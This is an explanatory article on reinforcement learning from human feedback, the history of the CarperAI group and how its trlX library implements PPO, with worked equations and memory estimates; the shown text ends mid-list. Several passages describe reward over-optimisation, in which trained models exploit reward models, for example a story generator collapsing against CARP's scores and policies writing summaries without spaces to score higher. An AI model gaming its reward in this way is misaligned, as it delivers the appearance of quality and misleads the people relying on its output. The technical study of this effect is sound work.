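# CarperAI and the open reproduction of reinforcement learning from human feedback

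## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why was it hard to reproduce in 2022?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then use the second model's scores to adjust the first. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to large language models, and it helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that answer requests. CarperAI was a research group that grew out of EleutherAI, a collective that builds open language models, and later joined Stability AI. It tried to make it possible for everyone else to do what the two laboratories had done, mainly through a software library called trlX.

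Language models need such training because they first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions. A model can predict text well and still follow instructions poorly.

### One post, two summaries

In an early large demonstration, OpenAI trained models to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he wants tips. Two of the models' summaries of this post are enough to illustrate the whole pipeline. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring and do. Summary B mentions that this is his first date ever, that they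 will cycle and that he is nervous.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. OpenAI's examples here were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. After this stage, a model can write something like summary A. But SFT raises the probability of whatever people wrote, so the model learns to copy careless examples as well as good ones. SFT also doesn't distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a slightly odd choice of word.

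Next comes the reward model. A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say B. From many thousands of such choices OpenAI trained a model that takes a post and a summary and gives back a single number, r. The starting point was the SFT model itself, with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of text. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
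```

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen summary. Suppose the labeler chose B, which scores 1.5, over A, which scores 0.5. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would pick B 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the model would have given the labeler's choice only a 27% chance, and the loss would be 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. This let OpenAI shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

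*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the percentages predicted by Anthropic's reward models with people's actual preferences. The two matched closely for models trained only on helpfulness judgments, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident. The match got worse at high scores. This matters because the last stage of training pushes the language model toward responses with high scores.

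That last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The SFT model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. No person has to read anything at this point. OpenAI ran a million such rounds for the summarisation project, according to its own web account, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. What the training maximises is the expected reward minus a penalty:

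```
E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_SFT )
```

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_SFT a frozen copy of the model from the SFT stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) over answers generated by π. It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge, and β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that is 20 times as likely under π as under π_SFT has its reward reduced by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points.

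Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs close to the text that the reward model saw in training. An experiment supports the second reason. They trained a series of models against one reward model, varying the strength of the penalty, and had labelers compare the outputs with the reference summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With more optimisation, the labelers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries, an effect known as reward over-optimisation.

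The laboratories disagreed about how much the penalty mattered. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100, the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have dropped it. They still saw over-optimisation. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised against only one. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then separated. An outsider who read both papers would have learned that over-optimisation happens, but would still have had to guess what coefficient to use.

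### What the laboratories published

OpenAI released 64,832 human comparisons from its summarisation project, along with a model card and code for running its trained 1.3-billion-parameter models. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "weights" are the values they have after training.) The repository, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, covers the SFT baseline, the reward model and the final model, and OpenAI has since archived it. OpenAI did not include the training code or the larger 6.7-billion-parameter models in the release.

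InstructGPT came two years later and was less open. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the same three stages to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and to a wide range of requests, including brainstorming and rewriting. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. To get more comparisons from each sitting, they showed a contractor four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They also mixed ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's performance on several public benchmarks and a stronger KL penalty did not fix this.

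The result drew attention because labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI published the equations, the dataset sizes, a long account of how it hired and instructed the contractors, and samples of the models' output. It did not release the weights, the training code or the preference data. Most of the prompts had come from customers trying out its commercial service.

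Anthropic's paper followed a month after OpenAI's. Its crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later, but did not release the models. Bai and colleagues also complained that alignment researchers commonly withheld such data, and called user privacy an "ostensible reason" for it. Anyone copying their method would skip OpenAI's SFT stage on human-written answers and start instead from a model trained to behave as though a prompt full of good example conversations always preceded its input.

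In the spring of 2022, outsiders could read the formulas and download two sets of human comparisons, one about summaries and one about helpful conversation. The companies kept the assistants and their training code in-house.

### What stood in the way

Memory was the most immediate obstacle. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) point out in *trlX*, the paper on CarperAI's library, that PPO needs three models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy and a reward model of similar size. Ordinary fine-tuning needs only the model in training.

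Whether RLHF seemed to need much computing depended on what it was compared with. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model (a GPU is the processor on which such training runs). For the largest InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day's work at a million billion operations per second. This was under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. They took this as a sign that alignment needs little computing, which is true for a company that has already trained GPT-3. A university group that downloads a free model has not done that training, so its natural comparison is with SFT. For the largest InstructGPT, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about a twelfth of what RLHF took.

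Using a small open model with Anthropic's public data saved money, but it was one of the hardest ways to reproduce RLHF. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small model's replies differed from those the reward model had been trained to judge. Bai and colleagues stopped some training runs early because they had become unstable, and found that small models were generally harder to stabilise. RLHF also lowered scores on standard language tests for models below about 10 billion parameters, while raising them for larger ones. According to crowdworkers, though, RLHF improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest.

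The laboratories also had trouble with unstable training. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used a 6-billion-parameter one instead. Bai and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning depends on many "tweaks and tricks" that people find only by experiment, and that they had little experience with it on large models. In a 2024 Interconnects interview, *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato, one of CarperAI's founders, advised launching some 300 PPO runs, stopping 99% of them within the first few steps, and keeping the three that look healthy. He guessed that OpenAI probably worked this way too. If he was even roughly right, a published recipe describes only the surviving runs and omits most of the work.

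*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives some idea of how much the papers left out. It carefully reproduces OpenAI's summarisation work using Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and lists more than 20 details that affect the outcome, starting with how the code splits posts into tokens. It came out three and a half years after the original. Others may have managed a reproduction sooner, as CarperAI claims to have done, but the gap suggests that data was not the main thing missing, since OpenAI's comparisons had been public the whole time.

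Data was missing for any task other than Reddit summaries and helpful chat, and it was expensive to collect. The summarisation comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and researchers also spent a good deal of time training the labelers and answering their questions. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. People also disagreed about which output was better. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63%.

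Finally, there was hardly any software. The obvious candidate was TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which Havrilla and colleagues describe as a small re-implementation of a 2019 OpenAI paper, built to steer the sentiment of generated text. Castricato tried PPO in 2021 and remembers TRL as "an abandoned library that was very buggy". He later built a competitor, so he is not a neutral judge, but his interviewer, who had written about RLHF for the company Hugging Face, also recalled that the company was not maintaining TRL at the time.

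EleutherAI was already training language models and releasing them with their training code. According to its own *Training LLMs*, several were the largest or most capable openly available models when they appeared. Its GPT-NeoX library can train models on the scale of GPT-3 across many machines. People outside the big companies therefore had pretrained models to work on, and EleutherAI also had a computing cluster, but they lacked a dependable way to train those models with human feedback as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

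### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Claims about open RLHF are easy to misread, because "reproducing" the laboratories' work can refer to a method, a result or a usable model.

Reproducing the *method* means building a pipeline that other people can run, with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. A working library is enough for this, but it is weak evidence of anything further, since the reward can rise while the text gets worse.

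Reproducing a *result* means measuring the same effect again. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. A reproduction has to come close to such figures on the same task, with human judges and the same baseline. The 2020 percentages compare the models' summaries with ones written by Reddit users, while the main InstructGPT percentages compare outputs with those of GPT-3 or OpenAI's own SFT model, so 70% in one paper and 70% in another don't necessarily mean the same thing.

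A *usable model* is one whose weights anyone can download and use for everyday requests, much as OpenAI's customers used InstructGPT. Building one doesn't require reproducing a published result, because a pipeline that differs from the published one at every step may still produce a pleasant assistant. An exact replica of the 2020 summariser would reproduce a published result but do little except summarise Reddit posts.

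## Where did CarperAI come from, and what became of it?

CarperAI grew out of an attempt to make a computer judge short stories. In 2021 Louis Castricato and other EleutherAI volunteers built CARP, a model that estimates how well a piece of criticism fits a passage of fiction. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1,378,696 critiques of passages from more than 80,000 unpublished stories. One half of CARP turns a passage into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a critique. Training moves the numbers for a passage and its own critique closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To find out whether a story is slow, a user can measure its similarity to the sentence "This kind of drags on".

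The team then asked 200 paid participants to choose suitable critiques for seven stories from a list of nine. CARP's scores tracked their choices better than three baselines built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter EleutherAI model about eight times the size of the largest CARP. The test was small, and Castricato later told Interconnects that the team had claimed only that the result held on a carefully built test set and a slightly larger one.

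A model that scores text against a stated preference can also serve as a reward model. Castricato says he first wanted critiques only for evaluation, but by October 2022 he and his colleagues had used CARP this way. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train a 750-million-parameter GPT-2 to write stories that CARP scored as, for example, sad or rich in imagery. For some preferences the generator exploited CARP's scoring and its output collapsed, while for others it learned nothing. The team then sorted the critiques into distinct classes and retrained CARP to separate them more sharply. In a study with human participants, stories from the generator trained with the new reward matched the requested preferences better than stories from a prompted GPT-NeoX-20B, which is more than twenty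 times as large.

This pipeline derived its reward from written critiques, while OpenAI's used choices between two outputs. Both used the same algorithm and had the same trouble with exploited rewards. The reinforcement learning ran on TRL, the neglected library that Castricato complained about, and took about an hour on a single GPU.

### From a fork to a laboratory

The models that EleutherAI was training needed more than one GPU. Castricato and Alex Havrilla, a researcher at Georgia Tech, forked TRL (made their own copy of its code) to add support for DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that spreads training over many GPUs. They planned to merge the change back into TRL. According to Castricato, they then realised that engineers at a company or a laboratory would want something built differently, and rewrote the whole library around EleutherAI's computing cluster. He says they realised only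 afterwards that other people could run it on their own clusters, and then decided to form CarperAI.

The record of changes to trlX fits this account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, attributes 40 of the repository's 337 commits (saved changes to the code) to Leandro von Werra, the author of TRL, presumably because trlX kept part of TRL's history.

EleutherAI's own history gives InstructGPT a larger role. EleutherAI writes that Castricato finished a project on preference learning in late 2021, felt limited by working in a single channel of its Discord server, and saw that nobody in open source was trying to build models like InstructGPT. He set out to build CarperAI in "mid spring 2022". Castricato says that he and Havrilla were not planning an organisation when they forked TRL. If both accounts are right, the fork came before that spring, at least several months before trlX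 had a public repository.

EleutherAI's difficulties also influenced the timing. Between April and July 2022 the collective went through what it called an "identity crisis". Its founders Connor Leahy and Sid Black had left to run Conjecture, an alignment company, and other members were joining OpenAI or Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Most contributors had day jobs. Stella Biderman, who later became EleutherAI's executive director, concluded that it was very hard to teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then keep them working for free. She spent that summer planning to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit institute. CarperAI faced the same problem but found a different source of money.

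### October 2022

The trlX repository was created on 3 October 2022, according to GitHub data collected by Ecosyste.ms. Later that month, a week after the release of trlX, CarperAI announced itself as the newest lab "within the EleutherAI research collective". It also presented a coalition of companies that would help train and release an open model that follows instructions.

The announcement listed Stability's name at the foot, next to the partners' names, but didn't explain its role. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported that Stability supported EleutherAI and had announced $101 million in new funding two days before the coalition went public. Humanloop, a partner that made software for collecting human feedback, named Stability in the headline of *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. In it, Humanloop's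 chief executive, Raza Habib, wrote that CarperAI would train the model on Stability's supercomputer.

Members kept more than one affiliation. The storytelling paper lists Castricato under CarperAI. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same month on how the collective does research, lists him under EleutherAI and Brown University, where he was a doctoral student.

By EleutherAI's count, CarperAI grew in eight months to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Some of them worked on projects other than RLHF. The group also released OpenELM, a library that uses language models for evolutionary search, and trained models to edit code.

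### Who owned CarperAI?

Partners, members and Stability AI described CarperAI's status in ways that are hard to reconcile. Two more descriptions appear in Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023), which announced two language models, and on CarperAI's page on Hugging Face, where it published its models.

| Source | Date | Description of CarperAI |
|---|---|---|
| CarperAI, announcement | October 2022 | A laboratory within EleutherAI, its "parent org" |
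| Habib | Undated, probably autumn 2022 | "A Stability AI company" and a subsidiary of Stability |
| EleutherAI, summary of its second year | Around the start of 2023 | One of three groups that left EleutherAI to start their own organisations |
| Stability AI | July 2023 | Stability's "CarperAI lab" |
| Castricato, in Interconnects | February 2024 | A group that formed first and joined Stability shortly afterwards |
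| CarperAI, Hugging Face page | Undated label | Non-profit |

The dates favour Castricato's version. He and Havrilla began as EleutherAI volunteers using EleutherAI's machines, well before anyone publicly connected the group with Stability. "Parent org" can't have had much legal meaning in October 2022, because EleutherAI was still a community on a chat server and did not incorporate until early 2023. The phrase makes more sense as a statement of origin.

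Habib's post is hard to reconcile with the other sources because it calls CarperAI a subsidiary but describes the coalition's model as a future project. It does not mention ChatGPT, so it was probably written before December 2022. If so, the move to Stability was under way, or at least agreed, within weeks of the public launch. This fits Castricato's "shortly after", though he gives no date. By July 2023 Stability was clearly treating the group as its own. The non-profit label on Hugging Face is weak evidence, because organisations choose it themselves when they set up a page.

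Some of the confusion probably arose because Stability was also paying for part of EleutherAI. EleutherAI credits Stability with "critical support" during its 2022 reorganisation, and The Decoder lists the company among the new institute's funders. A partner that saw Stability providing money and machines for the project could reasonably have called it a Stability project, while members who had worked together in EleutherAI's chat channels for two years considered it part of EleutherAI.

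### What Stability provided

Stability's most obvious contribution was computing power. Castricato told Interconnects that PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters typically took the group about 100 GPUs, far more than volunteers could pay for. The trlX release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms include scripts for training on the "Stability cluster". The group published a chatbot in the spring of 2023, and its documentation, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, stated that the work would have been impossible without Stability's support.

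Stability also provided jobs. Castricato's biography for a December 2023 workshop talk lists his earlier posts as head of large language models at Stability and team lead at CarperAI. It is less clear how many of the 13 full-time staff that EleutherAI counted were on Stability's payroll. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Castricato for Interconnects, put the number of full-time employees working on RLHF at five or more.

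Lambert said that Stability had probably drawn the group in with the promise of computing power, and that its employees did RLHF both in the open and for private industry, with all the private work under non-disclosure agreements. He said this so that Castricato wouldn't have to, and Castricato went on to talk about engineering problems without confirming or correcting him. The description is therefore a well-informed outsider's. If it is accurate, a group that wanted to make RLHF available to every laboratory was also gaining experience it could not publish. How much private work it did, and for whom, is unknown.

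Stability's branding became more prominent over time. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained the spring 2023 chatbot, but Stability AI named it StableVicuna and announced it as a Stability product. Stability credited Phung at the end of the announcement and thanked "Jonathan from CarperAI" for work on the online demonstration. The European Open Source AI Index names CarperAI as the chatbot's maker and describes the group as a research team spun out of EleutherAI.

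### ChatGPT arrives

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when the trlX repository was less than two months old. RLHF had mainly interested specialists, but many people suddenly wanted to know how it worked. Castricato remembers a surge in the repository's stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them. Within two weeks Hugging Face published an introduction, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is listed among the articles on Castricato's profile there. Lambert, who worked on it, says that Castricato supplied much of the information.

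Castricato says that the group designed trlX from the start for companies that had something like a thousand GPUs and an engineering team, already used DeepSpeed or a related system, and wanted to run RLHF on it. But the attention after ChatGPT came, at least at first, mostly from bloggers and hobbyists. He recalls working on a model with 40 billion parameters while strangers asked him for help with one of 400 million. He admits that the group "almost" wasn't in a position to benefit from the excitement.

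The bug reports and requests on GitHub give some idea of the extra work. According to Ecosyste.ms, 75 people opened 112 issues, and the maintainers labelled 46 of them as bugs. CarperAI's own members opened some of the issues, including 14 by Castricato, so the reports didn't all come from beginners. The group did accommodate small users. The repository's front page links to two notebooks that train GPT-2 in a web browser and lists settings to try when a GPU runs out of memory.

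Attention also brought in contributors, but a handful of people still did most of the programming. Ecosyste.ms counts 57 contributors. Leaving von Werra aside, the six most active accounts made 209 of the 337 commits, including 51 by Jonathan Tow. Castricato made seven or eight. Commits are a crude measure, since one can be a spelling correction or a month's work, but the figures suggest that roughly half a dozen people kept the library going, so the project could stall if a few of them changed jobs.

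### Departures and the end of development

Castricato left Stability in the summer of 2023 and went back to EleutherAI as a research scientist. He told Interconnects that he missed engineering and wanted to spend his days writing code. He mentioned no quarrel with Stability, though a non-disclosure agreement may have limited what he could say. Around the same time he began building what became Synth Labs, a company that sells tools for aligning models.

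That July, Stability and CarperAI jointly released the two Stable Beluga models, which were versions of Meta's LLaMA models with 65 and 70 billion parameters. Stability described training them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 600,000 synthetic examples and didn't mention reinforcement learning, even though CarperAI had been founded to spread RLHF. One prominent release doesn't prove a change of direction, since SFT was cheaper and often worked well enough, but it fits Castricato's complaint that PPO was very difficult at this scale.

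Little else appeared under CarperAI's name. Most of the models and datasets on the group's Hugging Face page were last changed between December 2022 and July 2023. An image model dates from September 2023, and one code model was changed in December 2024, though that may only have been an edit to its files. The group's paper on trlX appeared at a conference in December 2023, several months after Castricato left. The trlX repository was last changed on 8 January 2024.

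Stability's own troubles may have contributed, but the evidence is thin. Emad Mostaque, its founder and chief executive, resigned in March 2024. The newsletter item *Another CEO gone* (2024) reports that several others had already left the company, including important researchers behind Stable Diffusion, and that tensions may have been building for months. It also cites the enormous cost of training large models as a cause of turmoil across the industry. Mostaque resigned more than two months after the last change to trlX and well over half a year after Castricato left, so his resignation can't have caused either. Earlier pressure on Stability's budget might have done so, but neither Castricato nor the newsletter makes that connection.

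The later careers of members who did not go to Synth Labs are poorly documented. In early 2024, Castricato thought Havrilla was working with Meta, or had at least interned there, but wasn't sure. Lambert added that Havrilla had just published a paper on reasoning and mathematics. Shivanshu Purohit, listed in Castricato's workshop abstract as a co-author of the trlX paper, became EleutherAI's head of engineering. Biderman, another co-author, ran the institute. Both had been central to EleutherAI all along, so they are better seen as collaborators than as people who left CarperAI.

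Nobody formally closed the project. In March 2025 the trlX repository had 4,592 stars, and its owners had not marked it as archived, the usual sign on GitHub that development has ended. On Hugging Face, the StableVicuna demo is paused and the group's two other demos show errors. Ecosyste.ms later counted 4,647 stars and 99 open issues for trlX. In the most recent year of that count, people starred the repository 244 times and made 26 new copies, but the maintainers merged no changes.

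## How does trlX work?

A trlX user starts training with one function call, supplying either a function that scores the model's output or a fixed set of scored texts. If given a scoring function, trlX uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the model generates new text throughout training. If given scored texts, it uses implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), a form of offline reinforcement learning in which the model learns from the fixed examples and generates no text during training.

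CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's front page on GitHub, has a toy example of training with a reward function. It trains GPT-2 with a reward equal to the number of times the word "cats" appears in the text. In real RLHF, the function would return a reward model's score instead, but PPO would use it in the same way.

### One PPO training step

Suppose the policy, as researchers call the model being trained, is GPT-2. Given the prompt "My sister has", it generates "two", then "cats", then the special token that ends a text. trlX collects continuations like this for a whole batch of prompts. This is the slowest part of the step, and Havrilla and colleagues found that it can take ten times as long as computing the update. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023), the paper on a competing system from Microsoft, explains why. Generation makes up only about 20%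 of that system's computation, but the model has to run once for every new token, and the GPU spends most of that time fetching weights from memory. Training processes the whole text at once. trlX therefore lets the user set separate batch sizes for generation and training.

The text contains "cats" once, so the reward is 1, and trlX assigns it to the last token. A trained reward model needs more care because its training uses only the score at the end-of-text token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shows that the scores at other positions are almost always negative and meaningless. Its code gives a fixed score of −1 to any response that lacks that token, which also trains the language model to finish within the length limit.

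The trainer then subtracts the KL penalty, one token at a time. In the form that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives, the reward for each token is:

```
r_t = −β · ( log π(token) − log π_ref(token) )   [+ the score, on the last token only]
```

π_ref is the frozen reference model, which PPO uses only for this penalty, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the policy assigns "cats" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model assigns it 0.05, then with β = 0.05 the penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus instead.

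The penalty restrains the policy only if it is large enough relative to the rewards. The policy will eventually produce "cats cats cats". Suppose the reference model gives another "cats" a probability of 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.9. The penalty is then 0.05 × ln 900, about 0.34, while the extra word adds 1 to the reward, so β would have to be about three times as large to stop the repetition. trlX divides all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which at least keeps their scale similar across tasks. Havrilla and colleagues report that this helped significantly, provided that they did not also subtract the mean.

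Trained reward models have similar gaps. In two of the runs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, policies with a billion parameters reached divergences of about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalty took 2.5 and 4.25 points off their reward, but their total reward was still higher. These policies had started writing summaries with no spaces between the words. A GPT model used as a judge preferred these summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

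The trlX paper is inconsistent about which penalty CarperAI used. The main text gives a constant coefficient of 0.005, but the appendix gives 0.01 and lists a target divergence of 6, which would only make sense if the coefficient changed during training. Eight layers stayed trainable according to the main text, but eight were frozen according to the appendix. Anyone repeating the experiments should start from the released configuration files. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a coefficient of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models, but these aren't directly comparable with CarperAI's values because the reward scales may differ.

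The trainer now has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. For this it uses a value function, V, an extra output that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Suppose V is 0.2 after the prompt, 0.3 after "two" and 1.0 after "cats", and leave the KL penalty aside. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the OpenAI paper that introduced PPO, compute a token's advantage, meaning how much better things went than V predicted, from these differences:

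```
δ_t = r_t + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)
A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_(t+1)
```

CarperAI set γ to 1, so that later rewards count in full, and λ to 0.95. The differences δ are 0.1 for "two", 0.7 for "cats" and 0 for the end token, because V had already predicted its reward of 1. The advantages, calculated from the last token backwards, are 0 for the end token, 0.7 for "cats" and about 0.77 (0.1 + 0.95 × 0.7) for "two".

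"Two" gets more credit than "cats" because λ is close to 1. With λ at 0, "two" would get only 0.1, the amount V rose when the word appeared. A λ close to 1 makes credit depend less on V and more on how the text turned out, so words that happen to precede a lucky one share its credit. The luck averages out over many samples, which is one reason to use large batches. Havrilla and colleagues used at least 128 samples per iteration and found that smaller batches made training less stable. They also rescaled the advantages within each batch.

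Finally, the trainer changes the policy. Schulman and colleagues maximise this quantity:

```
E[ min( ρ_t · A_t ,  clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ],   where ρ_t = π_new(token) / π_old(token)
```

π_old is the policy that wrote the batch, and ε is typically 0.2. Say "cats" had a probability of 0.10 when GPT-2 wrote it. Its advantage is positive, so training raises the probability. At 0.12 the ratio ρ reaches 1.2, the clipped term stops growing, and there is nothing to gain from going further. Mistakes get no such protection. If a token has an advantage of −0.5 and its probability has somehow risen by half, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped one −0.6. The minimum picks −0.75, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. The same update trains V, by squared error, to predict rewards better.

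Clipping is useful because text is slow to generate, so the trainer reuses each batch. CarperAI made four passes over every batch. At the first gradient step ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* omits it from the code for trainers that take only one step per sample. Schulman and colleagues tested the alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random. Those were small networks learning to move from scratch, so the results may not carry over to a language model that is already fluent. Nathan Lambert similarly complained to Castricato in the Interconnects interview that people expect the tricks PPO needs for learning control from scratch to apply to fine-tuning too.

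Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the model before reinforcement learning began. If ten batches in a row each make a token 20% more likely, its probability grows about sixfold without triggering clipping.

### Fitting the models into memory

CarperAI often used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes 12 GB. With a reward model of the same size, the three models that PPO needs take 36 GB before any training happens. Training adds a gradient for every parameter, which takes another 12 GB. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages per parameter, which take 48 GB at four bytes each. The total is 96 GB, more than the 80 GB on the large A100 GPUs that CarperAI used for its memory tests. The intermediate results of each computation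 need additional memory, which grows with the length of the text and the batch size, so CarperAI's front page suggests that users who run out of memory process one text at a time, cut to 128 tokens.

The first saving comes from a design called Hydra, which *trlX* takes from DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper describing the chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind had to run five versions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, at once. It trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers in each version, and all five shared one frozen copy of the 64 layers below. At two bytes per parameter, five full copies would take 700 GB. Sharing the lower layers reduces this to about 250 GB, if all layers are the same size.

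In trlX, the policy, the value function and the reference model can share frozen layers. GPT-J has 28 layers, and if only the top eight are trainable, the reference needs its own copy of just those eight. The frozen layers also need no gradients or optimiser records. In gigabytes, the rough sums are:

| | All 28 layers trained | Top 8 layers trained, the rest shared |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 12 | 12 |
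| Reference model | 12 | 3.4 |
| Reward model | 12 | 12 |
| Gradients | 12 | 3.4 |
| Adam's running averages | 48 | 13.7 |
| Total | 96 | about 45 |

Havrilla and colleagues measured a similar saving. They trained models of up to 20 billion parameters to write text with positive sentiment and varied the number of frozen layers. At every size, they could freeze about half the layers without reducing the reward, and larger models then needed nearly 50% less memory. Freezing all but two layers hurt the larger models more, and the team guessed that these models do most of their task-specific computation in the middle layers. Sentiment is an easy target, and a harder task might need more trainable layers. But the team found that freezing also kept the policy closer to its starting point on harder tasks, and in some cases they could drop the KL penalty and the reference model with it.

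The second saving is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. At rank 1, the smallest possible size, these are a single column and a single row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, they contain 8,192 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. After training, the user can add the correction to the original matrix, so the finished model runs no slower. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three.

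CarperAI also found that LoRA, with rank-1 corrections, cut memory use to a third on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model still reached the maximum reward on the sentiment task, with only 0.03% of its parameters, or about two million, being trained. In the GPT-J example above, LoRA would remove almost all of the 60 GB used for gradients and running averages, leaving 36 GB, which probably explains why the reduction is about threefold. In principle, the separate copy of the reference model is also unnecessary, because the policy without its corrections is the reference model. Removing that copy would leave 24 GB.

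Havrilla and colleagues claim that Hydra, LoRA and DeepSpeed together reduce memory use on GPT-J by up to 75%, with little effect on the reward. The drop from 96 to 24 GB is also 75%, so the figure is plausible. However, it appears in the introduction without a breakdown, and the memory experiments used Pythia models rather than GPT-J. DeepSpeed also works partly by spreading the load over several GPUs, which reduces the memory needed on each GPU but not the total. This doesn't help someone who has only one GPU.

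Both savings are optional. The trlX documentation describes one setting for the number of trainable layers, which defaults to all of them, and another for LoRA.

### One GPU, one machine, many machines

For users with a single GPU, CarperAI recommended the basic PyTorch version of trlX with Hydra, LoRA and 8-bit Adam. 8-bit Adam stores each running average in one byte instead of four, which would reduce the 48 GB in the table to 12 GB. Havrilla and colleagues say that combining layer freezing with LoRA lets a "medium scale" model fit on one consumer GPU, but they don't give a size.

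People who had one machine with several GPUs were meant to use Accelerate, a Hugging Face library that works with DeepSpeed. The simplest way to use several GPUs is to put a copy of the model on each and give each copy different texts. DeepSpeed can also divide the gradients, optimiser state and weights among the GPUs. CarperAI trained models of up to 20 billion parameters on one machine this way.

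Larger models needed many machines and different software, either EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX or NVIDIA's NeMo-Megatron. These divide the work of running the model in up to three ways:

- Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces, so that every GPU computes part of every layer.
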